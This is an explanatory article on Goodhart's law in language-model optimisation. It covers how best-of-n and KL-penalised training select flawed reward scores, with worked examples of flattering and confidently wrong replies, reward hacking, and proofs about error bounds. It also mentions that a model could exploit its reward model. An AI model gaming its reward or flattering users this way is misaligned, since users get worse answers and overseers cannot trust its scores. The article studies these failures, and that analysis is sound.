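# Does keeping optimised text natural limit the error from optimising a flawed measure?

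## The question: flawed scores, optimisation and natural text

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide to quality once people or machines start optimising for it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a version of the point about British monetary policy in 1975. The same problem occurs in machine learning whenever a system searches for text with a high score and the score only roughly measures what people want. The highest-scoring text it finds tends to be worse than its score suggests. A common remedy is to keep the search close to ordinary writing, because the makers of the score worked from ordinary writing when they built it. How much error this removes depends on what "ordinary" and "error" mean, and researchers have defined each in several ways.

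### A long, confident, wrong answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what year a bridge in a small town opened. The right answer is 1932. The chatbot drafts a hundred replies and sends the one that a scoring model rates highest. One draft reads, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it was 1932." Another is three paragraphs long, names the engineer, describes the opening ceremony, and confidently gives the year as 1928. If the scoring model adds points for length and confidence, the chatbot sends the longer draft, with the wrong year.

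The bridge is made up, but scoring models with these biases exist. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five scoring models, four of them at or near the state of the art. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with a hedge. When the researchers put the hedge in front of the correct answer instead, the models' accuracy at picking it out dropped by an average of 22.6%. The results for length varied between models. The oldest did no better than chance at telling right from wrong solutions to school maths problems when both were of normal length (171 and 184 words on average), but it picked the right solutions at a high rate once another model had padded them to about 477 words. The developers of the newer models had curated their training data against this bias, and several of those models now sometimes make the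 opposite error, ranking a short wrong answer above a long right one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists further biases in current scoring models, including agreement with the user, redundant whitespace and invented supporting details.

The 1928 reply is grammatical and on topic, and a local history society could have printed it. Because nothing about it looks odd, requiring text to stay natural may not rule it out.

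### True value, proxy and error

Call the quality that people want the true value, V, and the score that the system optimises the proxy, U. The difference between them is the proxy error, X:

U = V + X

If the hedged 1932 reply deserves 3 points and gets 1, its error is −2. If the 1928 reply deserves 0 and gets 4, its error is +4. The search uses only the scores the replies get, 1 and 4.

In most current work the proxy is a reward model, a language model with its last layer changed so that it outputs a number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe the usual way to make one. People read a Reddit post and two summaries of it and pick the better summary. The reward model r gives each summary a score, and training adjusts the model until the difference in scores predicts the choice:

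P(people prefer y₁ to y₀) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)))

Here x is the post, and y₁ and y₀ are the summaries. A one-point lead for one summary is a prediction that people will prefer it about 73% of the time. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction. The error X therefore has a definite size only after we fix a zero and a scale for both U and V.

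V is also hard to measure. The people Stiennon and colleagues hired agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Experimenters who want to measure X exactly often replace human judgement with a gold reward model, usually a larger one, whose scores are treated as the truth. The proxy is then trained on the gold model's labels, and its error on any text is its score minus the gold model's. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this set-up in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and noted that its main limitation is that it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually intend.

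### Two ways to search

The bridge example used best-of-n, in which a language model (the reference model) writes n replies and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The reference model never changes. Its outputs serve as the working definition of ordinary text because they resemble the human writing it was trained on.

Reinforcement learning does change the model. The model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran this loop over two million replies, and they subtracted a charge for drifting away from the reference model:

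R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

In this formula π is the new model being trained, ρ is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model writes a reply ten times as often as the reference model would, the penalty for that reply is 2.3β. Averaged over everything the new model writes, the log ratio is the KL divergence between the two models, the standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, expressed in nats when the logarithms are natural. Gao and colleagues compute the KL divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 replies and about 10 for the best of 60,000. The penalty remains standard. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a typical part of training on human feedback and explains that a model trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward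 model's errors.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the model's outputs varied and to stop the model "from moving too far from the range where r is valid". In some tasks, they asked people to rate only the style of a passage and relied on the penalty to keep the passage coherent and on topic. Natural text was therefore part of the true value in those tasks, not only a means of keeping the score valid.

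### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 2017, Scott Garrabrant sorted the failures behind Goodhart's law into four kinds. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave each kind a simple formal model.

Noise alone can cause regressional error. If a reward model scores a hundred drafts of about equal quality and misjudges each by a small random amount, the top-scoring draft will mostly be the one with the largest error in its favour. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for a high proxy selects for both. They write that this effect "cannot be avoided", because any inexact measure must diverge from the goal somewhere in the tail. Their claim concerns the gap between score and value. If noise is the only problem, the highest-scoring draft is normally still the best choice, though it is less good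 than its score suggests. Gao and colleagues give one set of conditions for this: when value and noise are independent and both normally distributed, expected true value keeps rising with the proxy.

Extremal error is different because true value can fall. It appears when selection pushes into a region where the proxy no longer relates to the goal as it did where people observed the two together. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two variants. In the first, model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that works well enough in the original region and fails outside it. Gao and colleagues give a text example. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model gives higher scores to longer answers without limit, although extra length stops helping past some point. They also report seeing optimised models write very long answers where people would have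 preferred a short one. The second variant is a change in regime, where a different relationship holds beyond some boundary. A text example might be a page of random punctuation, which can hardly be judged for helpfulness and whose score is an accident of the model's parameters. Both examples are extremal, but only the punctuation looks strange. A twenty-page reply in faultless English can also lie far outside the reward model's training data.

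*Causal* error comes from raising a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but padding an answer makes it longer without adding information. The padded answer need not be extreme in any way; it may be exactly as long as the good answers in the training data. Under Garrabrant's test, causal error disappears if one only picks among existing texts, without changing them to raise the score. Best-of-n should therefore be free of it, while reinforcement learning should still be subject to it. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any selection on a feature that merely correlates with quality, and expect this error to look like regressional error in their data.

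Adversarial error requires another agent with a different goal. For example, a seller who learns that an answer-ranking model favours text with citations might fill an advertisement with footnotes to raise its score. A language model with its own aims could in principle exploit its reward model in the same way, though Gao and colleagues judged the systems they studied in 2022 too weak to do so.

The remedy comes from Garrabrant's advice on extremal error. He recommended choosing an option with a high proxy score, but not one so high that the option falls in a domain drastically different from the one in which the proxy was learned. He offered this advice only for extremal error; for regressional error, he advised finding a proxy that tracks the goal more closely.

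### The argument for confinement

There is a good argument for keeping to ordinary text, which the style experiments by Ziegler and colleagues illustrate. Their reward model could learn a style from 5,000 human comparisons, each among four continuations of 24 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). People had therefore read about 20,000 continuations, all sampled from an ordinary language model. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, roughly 10^113 different strings of that length are possible, nearly all of them gibberish. Training pulled the scores towards human judgement only on text like the 20,000 continuations. Some of the other strings will have enormous scores for no good reason, and an unrestricted search selects for them. Ziegler and colleagues expected their method to produce incoherent continuations without the penalty. Keeping to ordinary text rules out the high-scoring gibberish,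 and it should exclude few useful answers, since the answers people want are nearly always ordinary text.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the premise in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They collected replies that language models wrote during reinforcement learning and paired each with the unoptimised model's reply to the same prompt. Then they checked whether the proxy and a gold reward model scored the same reply higher. When every token in the optimised reply could occur at that point in the reward model's training data, the two agreed 75.91% of the time, about as often as on a held-out test set. When some token could not, agreement fell to 58.10%, where chance would give 50%. The proxy does seem to be weakest on unfamiliar text. Some of the drop may come from heavier optimisation, though, because unfamiliar replies became more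 common as training went on and so had, on the whole, been optimised more.

Even on familiar text, the proxy picked the wrong winner about a quarter of the time. Dai and colleagues assume a well-trained reward model and treat a poor one as a separate problem from an earlier stage of training. But that problem also bears on the argument as a whole, which depends on errors being small on whichever ordinary text a search selects. Training makes errors small only on average, over the sort of text in the data, while a search selects the text that scores highest. That text can be ordinary and still have a large error. The 1928 reply is as ordinary as the 1932 one, and the flattering replies from the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 were ordinary too.

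### Three meanings of "staying natural"

People informally picture natural text as a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all strings, with readable writing on it and noise everywhere else. Turning this picture into a rule requires deciding what the rule restricts, and at least three versions are in use.

A support constraint admits any text that could occur naturally, and it treats rare text the same as common text. Dai and colleagues' rule is of this type. It accepts a token in its context if the token's probability in the reward model's training data is above zero. Standard language models give every token at least a tiny positive probability, so a rule that relies on such a model needs a higher cut-off to exclude anything.

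A likelihood threshold accepts a text only if the reference model gives it at least a set probability. Raw probability works poorly for this because it shrinks as a text gets longer. A sensible 200-token answer whose tokens each had a one-in-four chance has a total probability of about 10^−120, so a threshold strict enough to exclude short nonsense would also exclude this answer. Researchers therefore often divide the log probability by length. For example, Fein and colleagues divide by the number of bytes when they measure how common a reply is for its prompt.

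A distance constraint applies to the whole distribution of outputs, not to individual texts. It is usually a KL penalty, but it can also be a fixed limit on KL divergence, measured in nats. Its results can differ greatly from those of the other two. Suppose a model behaves exactly like the reference model 99% of the time and otherwise produces one string of gibberish to which the reference model gives a probability of e^−100. Its KL divergence is about 0.94 nats, less than the formula above gives for keeping the best of six replies, even though one reply in a hundred is gibberish. Now suppose a model always gives the same readable reply, to which the reference model gives a probability of one in a million. Its KL divergence is 13.8 nats, more than for best-of-60,000, even though its output is always ordinary text. Dai and colleagues similarly object that the region the KL penalty allows does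 not match the region where the reward model is accurate.

### Three quantities to bound

"Limiting the error" is just as ambiguous. It could mean limiting the worst error, which is the largest X on any text that the rule admits. This is the most demanding of the three meanings, because the limit would cover every text the search could return, however thorough it was.

One could instead hope to limit the overestimate, which is the average of X over the texts that optimisation selects. Gao and colleagues measure this as the gap between proxy and gold scores, and interpret it as how far the actual reward falls short of what the proxy predicted. The overestimate matters to anyone who uses the score to judge how good the system is.

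The loss of true value is measured on V alone, as how far optimisation has pushed V below its best earlier level or below its level before any optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses this loss to define reward hacking, which occurs when optimisation shifts a model towards outputs that raise the proxy and degrade the true reward. The related term overoptimisation refers to the stage of training at which the proxy still rises while true value falls.

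A growing overestimate is easy to confuse with a loss of true value, but true value falls only while the overestimate grows faster than the score. Suppose the average score starts at 0 with no average error. If optimisation raises the score to 3 and the overestimate to 2, true value rises to 1, so the optimisation was worth doing even though the score is badly inflated. If further optimisation raises the score to 4 and the overestimate to 3.5, true value drops to 0.5, which is below its peak but still above its starting point.

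Three versions of the rule and three quantities make nine questions, and the answer can be yes to some and no to others. For example, the theorems about KL divergence concern averages, and a limit on an average still allows a rare, terrible reply. Similarly, a filter that catches every strange string still lets the 1928 answer through.

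## Mathematics of selection: how error grows among ordinary texts

Suppose the restriction works perfectly, and the system sends only texts that the reference model wrote by itself. The optimiser can then only make some of these texts more common and others rarer. Even so, the error can grow without limit. As it grows, true value may rise or fall, depending on how good the reference model's high-scoring texts were before optimisation.

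### Selecting by score leaves the mix unchanged

For a single prompt, we can sort every reply the reference model might write into bins by proxy score. If a quarter of the replies in the bin for score 4 are correct, a winner from that bin has a 25% chance of being correct, because best-of-n selects only by score and doesn't favour correct replies over wrong ones with the same score. A larger n makes a winner from a high bin more likely, but doesn't change the share of correct replies in each bin.

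The formulas show the same thing. Gui, Garbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, give the probability that best-of-n returns a reply y, assuming no ties:

πₙ(y) = n F(U(y))^(n−1) ρ(y)

Here ρ(y) is the reference model's probability for the reply, and F(U(y)) is the share of its replies that score lower. Any of the n draws could be the winner, and the other n − 1 must all score below it. The factor in front of ρ(y) depends only on the reply's score. If ties are broken at random, the factor for a reply with score u becomes [F(u)ⁿ − F₋(u)ⁿ] / [F(u) − F₋(u)], where F(u) is now the share of replies scoring u or less and F₋(u) is the share scoring strictly less. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) derives this version, which also depends only on the score.

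Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at a different reweighting. If training found the exact optimum of the penalised reward, the new model would be

π*(y) = ρ(y) e^(U(y)/β) / Z

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a paper on training image generators, compare two outputs under this formula:

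π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ρ(y₁) / ρ(y₂)] × e^((U(y₁) − U(y₂))/β)

At β = 1, a three-point lead in score multiplies the odds by about 20. When two outputs have the same score, the factor is 1 and their odds stay as they were under the reference model. He and colleagues consider this a fault, because an image that the reference model rarely makes stays rare even when it scores as well as a common one. It also means that correct and wrong replies with the same score keep their old proportions.

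Everything then comes down to one curve. Let m(u) be the average true value of the reference model's replies that score u. After optimisation, the average true value is

average V = sum over all scores u of (new share of replies scoring u) × m(u)

The optimiser controls the shares and cannot touch m.

All of this holds for one prompt at a time. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* points out that reweighting a pool of replies to many prompts matches reweighting prompt by prompt only if Z is the same for every prompt. A pooled curve could mislead badly. For example, if easy questions get both higher scores and better answers, the pooled curve can rise even when the higher-scoring answers to each question are the worse ones.

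### A curve that keeps rising

In the simplest case the error is pure noise. Let V and X be independent standard normal variables (mean 0, standard deviation 1). They have the same distribution and add up to the score, so on average each accounts for half of it, and m(u) = u/2.

The score is normal with variance 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal averages 2.51, so the best-scoring of 100 drafts has an average score of 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55. Its true value averages half of that, about 1.77, so the score overestimates it by the same amount. For 10,000 draws the largest averages 3.85, which gives an average score of about 5.45 and a true value and overestimate of about 2.72 each. The average overestimate has no upper limit as the number of drafts, n, increases, but it grows slowly, since in this example it never exceeds the square root of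 ln n. True value grows at the same pace, so the extra 9,900 drafts were worth having if they were easy to produce.

The ideal KL-penalised model moves along the same line. Its average score is 2/β, of which 1/β is true value and 1/β is error, so halving the penalty coefficient β doubles all three.

Signal and noise need not be equally strong. Gao and colleagues prove the general formula for independent, normally distributed V and X:

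E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The bracket is how far the reply scored above average, and the fraction at the end is the share of that lead that is real. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, a reply that scores 4 points above average is on average only 1 point better. If the error has a ninth of the variance, the same reply is on average 3.6 points better. Gao and colleagues show that the formula holds approximately when the error is not normally distributed, provided it stays within narrow limits and V is still normal.

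A proxy with equal variances of V and X is close to the accuracy that reward models achieve. If both are standard normal, the proxy ranks a random pair of replies correctly exactly 75% of the time. Dai and colleagues found agreement of about 76% between proxy and gold model on familiar text. This doesn't show that their reward model's errors are normal or independent of quality, but it does mean that a proxy of ordinary accuracy could have a score lead that is half error.

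A naturalness rule cannot help here, because every reply is an ordinary sample from the reference model and the inflated ones look like the rest. The inflation is predictable, though. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 overview of open problems in the theory of rational agents, calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart error to beat and recommends "just use Bayes", which in this example means halving the score to estimate the true value. This correction depends on the normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when the error has a heavier tail than the true value, the relation between score and value can reverse among the top scores.

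### A curve that turns down

Now suppose the reference model writes three kinds of reply. Ninety per cent are plain answers, with a proxy score and a true value of 1. Nine per cent are good answers, with a proxy score and a true value of 2. The remaining one per cent only flatter the user, and have a proxy score of 3 but a true value of 0. All three kinds are fluent, and the reference model writes them before any optimisation.

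Best-of-n returns a plain answer only if all n drafts are plain, which has probability 0.9ⁿ. It returns a flattering one unless all n drafts avoid flattery, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. For ten drafts:

- plain: 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349
- good: 0.99¹⁰ − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.904 − 0.349 ≈ 0.556
- flattering: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096

The average true value is 0.349 × 1 + 0.556 × 2 + 0.096 × 0 ≈ 1.46. For any n, this average is 2 × 0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ.

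| Drafts (n) | Plain | Good | Flattering | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 34.9% | 55.6% | 9.6% | 1.75 | 1.46 |
| 17 | 16.7% | 67.6% | 15.7% | 1.99 | 1.52 |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 36.6% | 63.4% | 2.63 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | about 0 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | 3.00 | about 0 |

True value peaks at 17 drafts. From 62 drafts on, the user would do better with a single unselected reply. At 1,000 drafts, nearly every reply the system sends is worthless, yet a reader who checked each one for naturalness would pass them all. The model has also not moved very far from the reference model by the usual measure. A system that sends only flattering replies, in their original proportions, is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from the reference model, and best-of-n cannot exceed that distance here because so many replies tie for the top score.

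A small test could easily miss the problem. If someone checks 50 random replies by hand, there is a 60% chance that none of them is flattering, and the curve will then appear to rise all the way.

The two methods of optimisation also behave differently on the same curve. Best-of-10 multiplies the odds of a good answer over a plain one by 16, and those of a flattering answer over a plain one by 25. The KL-penalised formula multiplies the odds by the same factor for each extra point, so if one point multiplies them by 16, two points multiply them by 256. Its average true value therefore never gets above 1.14 in this example, at any β. The formula also responds to the size of the scores, while best-of-n uses only their order. If the flattering score rose from 3 to 30, best-of-n would return exactly what it did before, but the KL-penalised model at β = 1 would write almost nothing but flattery.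 *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) carries best-of-n's reliance on order over to a training objective modelled on it.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, computes a similar example with five outputs. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, average true value under best-of-n rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10. Wahi then moves the main error to the most common output, which is worth nothing and which the base model produces half the time. That output now scores highest, so both best-of-n and the KL-penalised formula lower average true value from the start. Staying close to the reference model therefore doesn't protect against error when the proxy mis-scores what the model usually writes.

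Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used a reward model to score 60,000 replies from a small language model to one prompt. They set the true value equal to the score except among the top scorers, where they made it fall as the score rose. True value under best-of-n eventually fell too as n grew. Even when the disagreement covered only the top 5% of replies, a softened version of best-of-n, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring draft, did about 10% better than the ordinary version from around 50 drafts onwards. The softened version still selects by score alone, so it gains only by picking more replies with scores at which the true value is higher.

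Khalaf and colleagues also list four courses that true value can take as n grows: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and decline from the start. Their theorem that no other course is possible for any bounded true value is too strong. If one in a hundred of the flattering replies above instead scored 4 and were worth 2, average true value would be 1.46 at ten drafts, 0.19 at a thousand and 1.26 at ten thousand, so it would change direction twice. The claim holds if the curve m changes direction at most once, but knowing whether a real curve does requires checking true value at high scores.

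### Is the flattery regressional or extremal?

The rising curve is a textbook case of regressional error. The falling one is harder to place, and the literature supports two readings.

On one reading it is extremal. Manheim and Garrabrant model a change in regime by setting the goal equal to the proxy plus one constant up to a threshold, and to the proxy plus another constant above it. The three kinds of reply fit that model exactly, because true value equals the score for scores up to 2 and the score minus 3 for higher scores. "Extremal" here refers to the score, and the definition does not depend on whether the text looks unusual.

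On the other reading, the failure lies inside the distribution. Manheim and Garrabrant also compare extremal error to prediction out of sample, but flattering replies are in the sample, and anyone who labelled a thousand replies would see about ten of them. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional error to interpolation and extremal error to extrapolation, and adds that "typical" outputs avoid the extremal kind. A flattering reply is typical English, but a system that flatters everybody is not typical of the reference model. Whether the failure counts as extremal therefore depends on whether "typical" applies to single texts or to the system's whole output.

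The disagreement has practical consequences, as Gao and colleagues' explanation of their own results shows. They expect extremal error, which they describe as samples shifting out of the reward model's training distribution, to be the main reason their gold scores eventually fell. But they had trained their reward models on pairs of replies from the policy, the same kind of source from which best-of-n draws its candidates. Best-of-n can therefore only concentrate on kinds of reply that could have appeared in the training data, even if few did. For best-of-n, "out of distribution" has to mean rare in the training data, and such text can be perfectly natural. They argue more carefully from the formula that, since independent normal noise alone cannot make the gold score fall, the cause must be either noise of another shape or another kind of error.

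Garrabrant's advice for extremal error was to avoid scores that are too high. In the flattery example, this means stopping at 17 drafts, and it works. Limiting the search to natural text is a different rule, and it has no effect in that example. The two rules agree only where the highest-scoring texts are strange.

Distinguishing random noise from systematic bias is more useful. Retraining the reward model on fresh data would shift noise like that in the normal example onto different replies. Averaging four reward models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter. The best-of-100 reply then has an expected score of about 2.80 and an expected quality of about 2.24, compared with 3.55 and 1.77 for a single model. If all four models reward flattery, averaging does not reduce that bias. Wahi makes the same point about panels of judges, which can all favour verbosity or familiar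 phrasing. More labels would correct a reward model that had seen too few flattering replies, but if the labellers enjoy flattery, more labels would train the model to reward it more reliably.

Bias does not always lower true value. Wahi notes that a proxy that adds the same constant to every score still ranks replies perfectly. If the flattering replies above were worth 2.5 instead of 0, the proxy would still overrate them, but more drafts would always help. Noise can also lower true value if its tail is heavy enough. So we need the curve to predict a loss of true value, because knowing whether the error is bias or noise is not enough.

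### Where training departs from reweighting

Best-of-n reweights texts by score exactly, but reinforcement learning does so only in the ideal case. Real training differs from that ideal in ways that affect the argument.

One difference is that replies share parameters, so training that raises the probability of one reply also affects every other. A reply can therefore become more common because it resembles a high scorer. Suppose a long, informative answer scores well. The update may lengthen answers in general, even when the extra length adds no information. The bin at score 4, which used to hold mostly informative answers, then holds more padded ones, and its average true value falls. This is the causal error in Garrabrant's scheme. Training could also improve a bin, for instance if the model learned a method that produces correct answers.

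The available evidence does not settle how much the mix changes in practice. Gao and colleagues found that, at the same proxy score, reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores than best-of-n, but later reached a higher peak gold score. This does not quite prove that the mix changed, because two methods can spread their replies differently over one fixed curve and end up with different averages, as best-of-n and the KL-penalised formula did in the flattery example. They also set the explicit penalty to zero (β = 0) in most of their training runs. The ideal formula no longer applies in those runs, because the optimum is the highest-scoring string of any kind, and how natural the output remains depends on where training stops.

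Training can also reach texts that the reference model would hardly ever write. Either method could in principle produce any text, since no string has a probability of zero, but Wahi argues that what counts is whether a search can find the text within a realistic budget. If one reply in a billion exploits a flaw in the reward model, best-of-1,000 will find it about once in a million prompts. Reinforcement learning may reach it through partial versions that each score a little better, and the trained model can then write the exploit every time.

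The ideal KL-penalised model faces the same danger. A string of gibberish with probability e^−100 under the reference model becomes as common as all ordinary replies combined if it scores 100β higher than they do, which is only 10 points at β = 0.1. The unchanged-mix argument still holds, because the string was always part of the reference distribution and the curve m extends to its score. But nobody could have measured that part of the curve by sampling from the reference model, since the string would turn up once in about 10^43 draws.

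## Mathematics of limits: what closeness to ordinary text guarantees

Labelling a sample of the reference model's replies gives an estimate of the proxy error on ordinary text. The optimised system writes those texts in different proportions, so its error may be much larger. A guarantee has to bound this second error in terms of the first. How tight the bound can be depends on whether the constraint limits which texts the system may write, how much more often it may write each one, or only how far its outputs move from the reference model's on average.

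### Allowing any text that could occur

A support constraint guarantees only that the system's average error is at most the largest error on any text it allows. An optimiser that always produces the text with the largest error reaches this bound.

Knowing the average error on ordinary text does not tighten this guarantee. An average absolute error of 0.03 could come from an error of 3 on one reply in a hundred, as in the flattery example, or from an error of 3,000 on one reply in 100,000. A support constraint allows the optimiser to send the reply with the large error every time.

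A likelihood threshold does slightly better. A reply that the reference model writes with probability p contributes p times its absolute error to the average absolute error, so its error can be at most that average divided by p. With an average of 0.03 and a threshold of 1%, no admitted reply has an error above 3. This could be useful for one-word answers, but for a 200-token reply with a probability of 10^−120, the limit is 3 × 10^118.

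Dai and colleagues built a training method on the support constraint. It uses a value function, which estimates how much reward a partly written reply will go on to earn. The method keeps this estimate if the next token has support in the reward model's training data, and otherwise replaces it with the lowest possible return. They prove that training then improves the model step by step until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

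"Best" in this theorem means best by the proxy reward. In the flattery example every reply has support, so the policy that is best by the proxy flatters every user and has a true value of 0. In experiments, however, the gold reward kept rising under this method with all three proxies (774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters), while most of the five methods that Dai and colleagues compared it with overoptimised. The proxies must therefore have been accurate enough on supported text for the search to help, and the theorem assumes this accuracy.

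### Capping how much more common a text can become

Now suppose the optimised model π may write no text more than C times as often as the reference model ρ does. Then

Σ π(y) |X(y)| ≤ C × Σ ρ(y) |X(y)|

The left side is the average absolute error after optimisation, and the sum on the right is the average before it. The proof replaces each π(y) with its upper bound, Cρ(y). Best-of-n satisfies the cap with C = n, because a reply with probability p appears among n drafts with probability at most np.

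In the flattery example, the reference model makes an error of 3 on 1% of its replies and no error on the rest, so its average error is 0.03. For the best of ten drafts, the bound is therefore 0.3 and the actual average error is 0.29. For the best of 100 drafts, the bound is 3 and the actual average error is 1.90.

The bound also guarantees a minimum true value, because true value is the score minus the error. The best of ten drafts has an average score of 1.75, so its average true value is at least 1.45, compared with 1.08 for an unselected reply. Someone who could see only the scores and knew that the average error was 0.03 could pick the number of drafts with the highest guaranteed minimum. That number is 15, which gives an actual true value of 1.51, almost the same as the peak of 1.52 at 17 drafts.

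Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used this kind of reasoning to design the quantiliser. It ranks the options by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting each option by its probability in the reference distribution. Each option in that fraction becomes 1/q times as common, so the expected harm rises by at most the same factor. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the need for such a limit with a system tasked only with making money on the stock market, which might cause a crash because its goal includes nothing about crashes.

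On the flattery example, a quantiliser can beat best-of-n. The top 10% of replies is nine parts good answers and one part flattery, so its average true value is 1.8, higher than best-of-n reaches with any number of drafts. Its average error is 0.3, which equals the bound for C = 10. The top 1% is all flattery, with a true value of 0 and an error of 3, which equals the bound for C = 100. Since the example reaches the bound, the cap and the average error alone can't give a tighter one. Changing q from 10% to 1% lowers the true value from 1.8 to 0, and someone has to choose q without seeing the true values.

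Reinforcement learning doesn't normally keep to such a cap. Even the ideal KL-penalised model multiplies a reply's probability by e^(U/β)/Z, which can be very large for a high score. Capping each token's probability ratio separately doesn't solve this, because the ratios multiply. If each of 200 tokens may become 1.1 times as likely, the whole reply may become 1.1^200, or about 190 million, times as likely.

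### A KL budget when large errors are rare enough

A KL budget is looser than a ratio cap. A cap of C keeps the KL divergence at or below ln C, but a model with a small KL divergence can still make a few texts far more common. To bound the error using KL, we therefore also need to know how quickly errors become rare as they get larger.

Suppose the error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ. Roughly, this means that large errors become rare at least as fast as they would under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then

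(average X under π) − (average X under ρ) ≤ σ √(2 KL)

The proof starts from an inequality that holds for any π and any positive number λ:

λ × (average X under π) ≤ KL + ln(average of e^(λX) under ρ)

For sub-Gaussian error, the last term is at most λ × (average X under ρ) + λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ shows that the average error rises by at most KL/λ + λσ²/2. This expression is smallest at λ = √(2 KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 KL). *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a closely related bound that Russo and Zou proved for choosing one item from a list of noisy numbers.

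For well-behaved noise, the bound is close to the actual rise in average error. Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 3.62 nats, so the average error can rise by at most 2.69σ. If the proxy is pure normal noise, it rises by 2.51σ. Because the bound grows with the square root of the KL divergence, quadrupling the divergence only doubles the bound.

The difficulty is that σ has to cover even texts that nobody will ever sample. Suppose the proxy overrates the earlier string of gibberish, which has probability e^−100, by 1,000 points. Because of this string alone, σ must be at least about 71, even if an estimate based on every reply anyone has seen would be 1. The model that writes the string 1% of the time, with a divergence of 0.94 nats, has an average error of about 10. With σ = 1, the formula would have put the error below 1.4.

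### When the error has a heavy tail

No value of σ works for heavy-tailed errors, whose large values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL budget puts no limit on the average of such errors. If the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any average score, however high, and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches that score within that budget.

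To construct such a policy, choose a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of all replies that score above t to c/t, for some constant c, and scale the other replies down slightly to compensate. The boosted replies each score more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) × ln(1 / probability of scoring above t under ρ)

With a heavy tail, the logarithm eventually grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

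For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. The reference model then makes an error above 10,000 once in a trillion replies. If the optimised model makes such errors once in a thousand replies, its average error rises by about 15, while its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.02 nats. Errors above a million in one reply per 100,000 would raise the average by the same amount, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the chance of an error above t were e^−t instead, the same rise would require about 15 nats at any high threshold. With a normal tail, the required divergence would increase with the threshold.

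The other 999 replies in a thousand keep their old proportions, so true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value is light-tailed, its average must return to the reference model's level as the KL divergence goes to zero. They call it catastrophic Goodhart when the proxy reward is enormous but the system is no better than before. Of the three quantities that a bound might limit, only the overestimate grows without limit here. True value doesn't have to fall below its starting point.

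The theorem also applies to language models, even though they choose one token at a time rather than whole texts. In text generation, the tokens so far determine the state, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Every reweighting of whole texts therefore corresponds to some set of token probabilities.

It is less clear whether training would find such a policy. With a fixed penalty β, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence will increase together, and true value may then rise too. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some runs. A fixed target limits how high a light-tailed true value can go but does not limit the proxy reward. In their informal model, a system can adjust the quality of its ordinary replies, how often it uses exploits and how severe each exploit is. Once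 the proxy reward is large, lowering quality reduces it less than exploiting less often would, so the system uses the KL divergence it is allowed on exploits.

A bounded reward, such as one that passes through a sigmoid function, rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but it has a drawback when the true value itself takes extreme values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses if its reward were capped.

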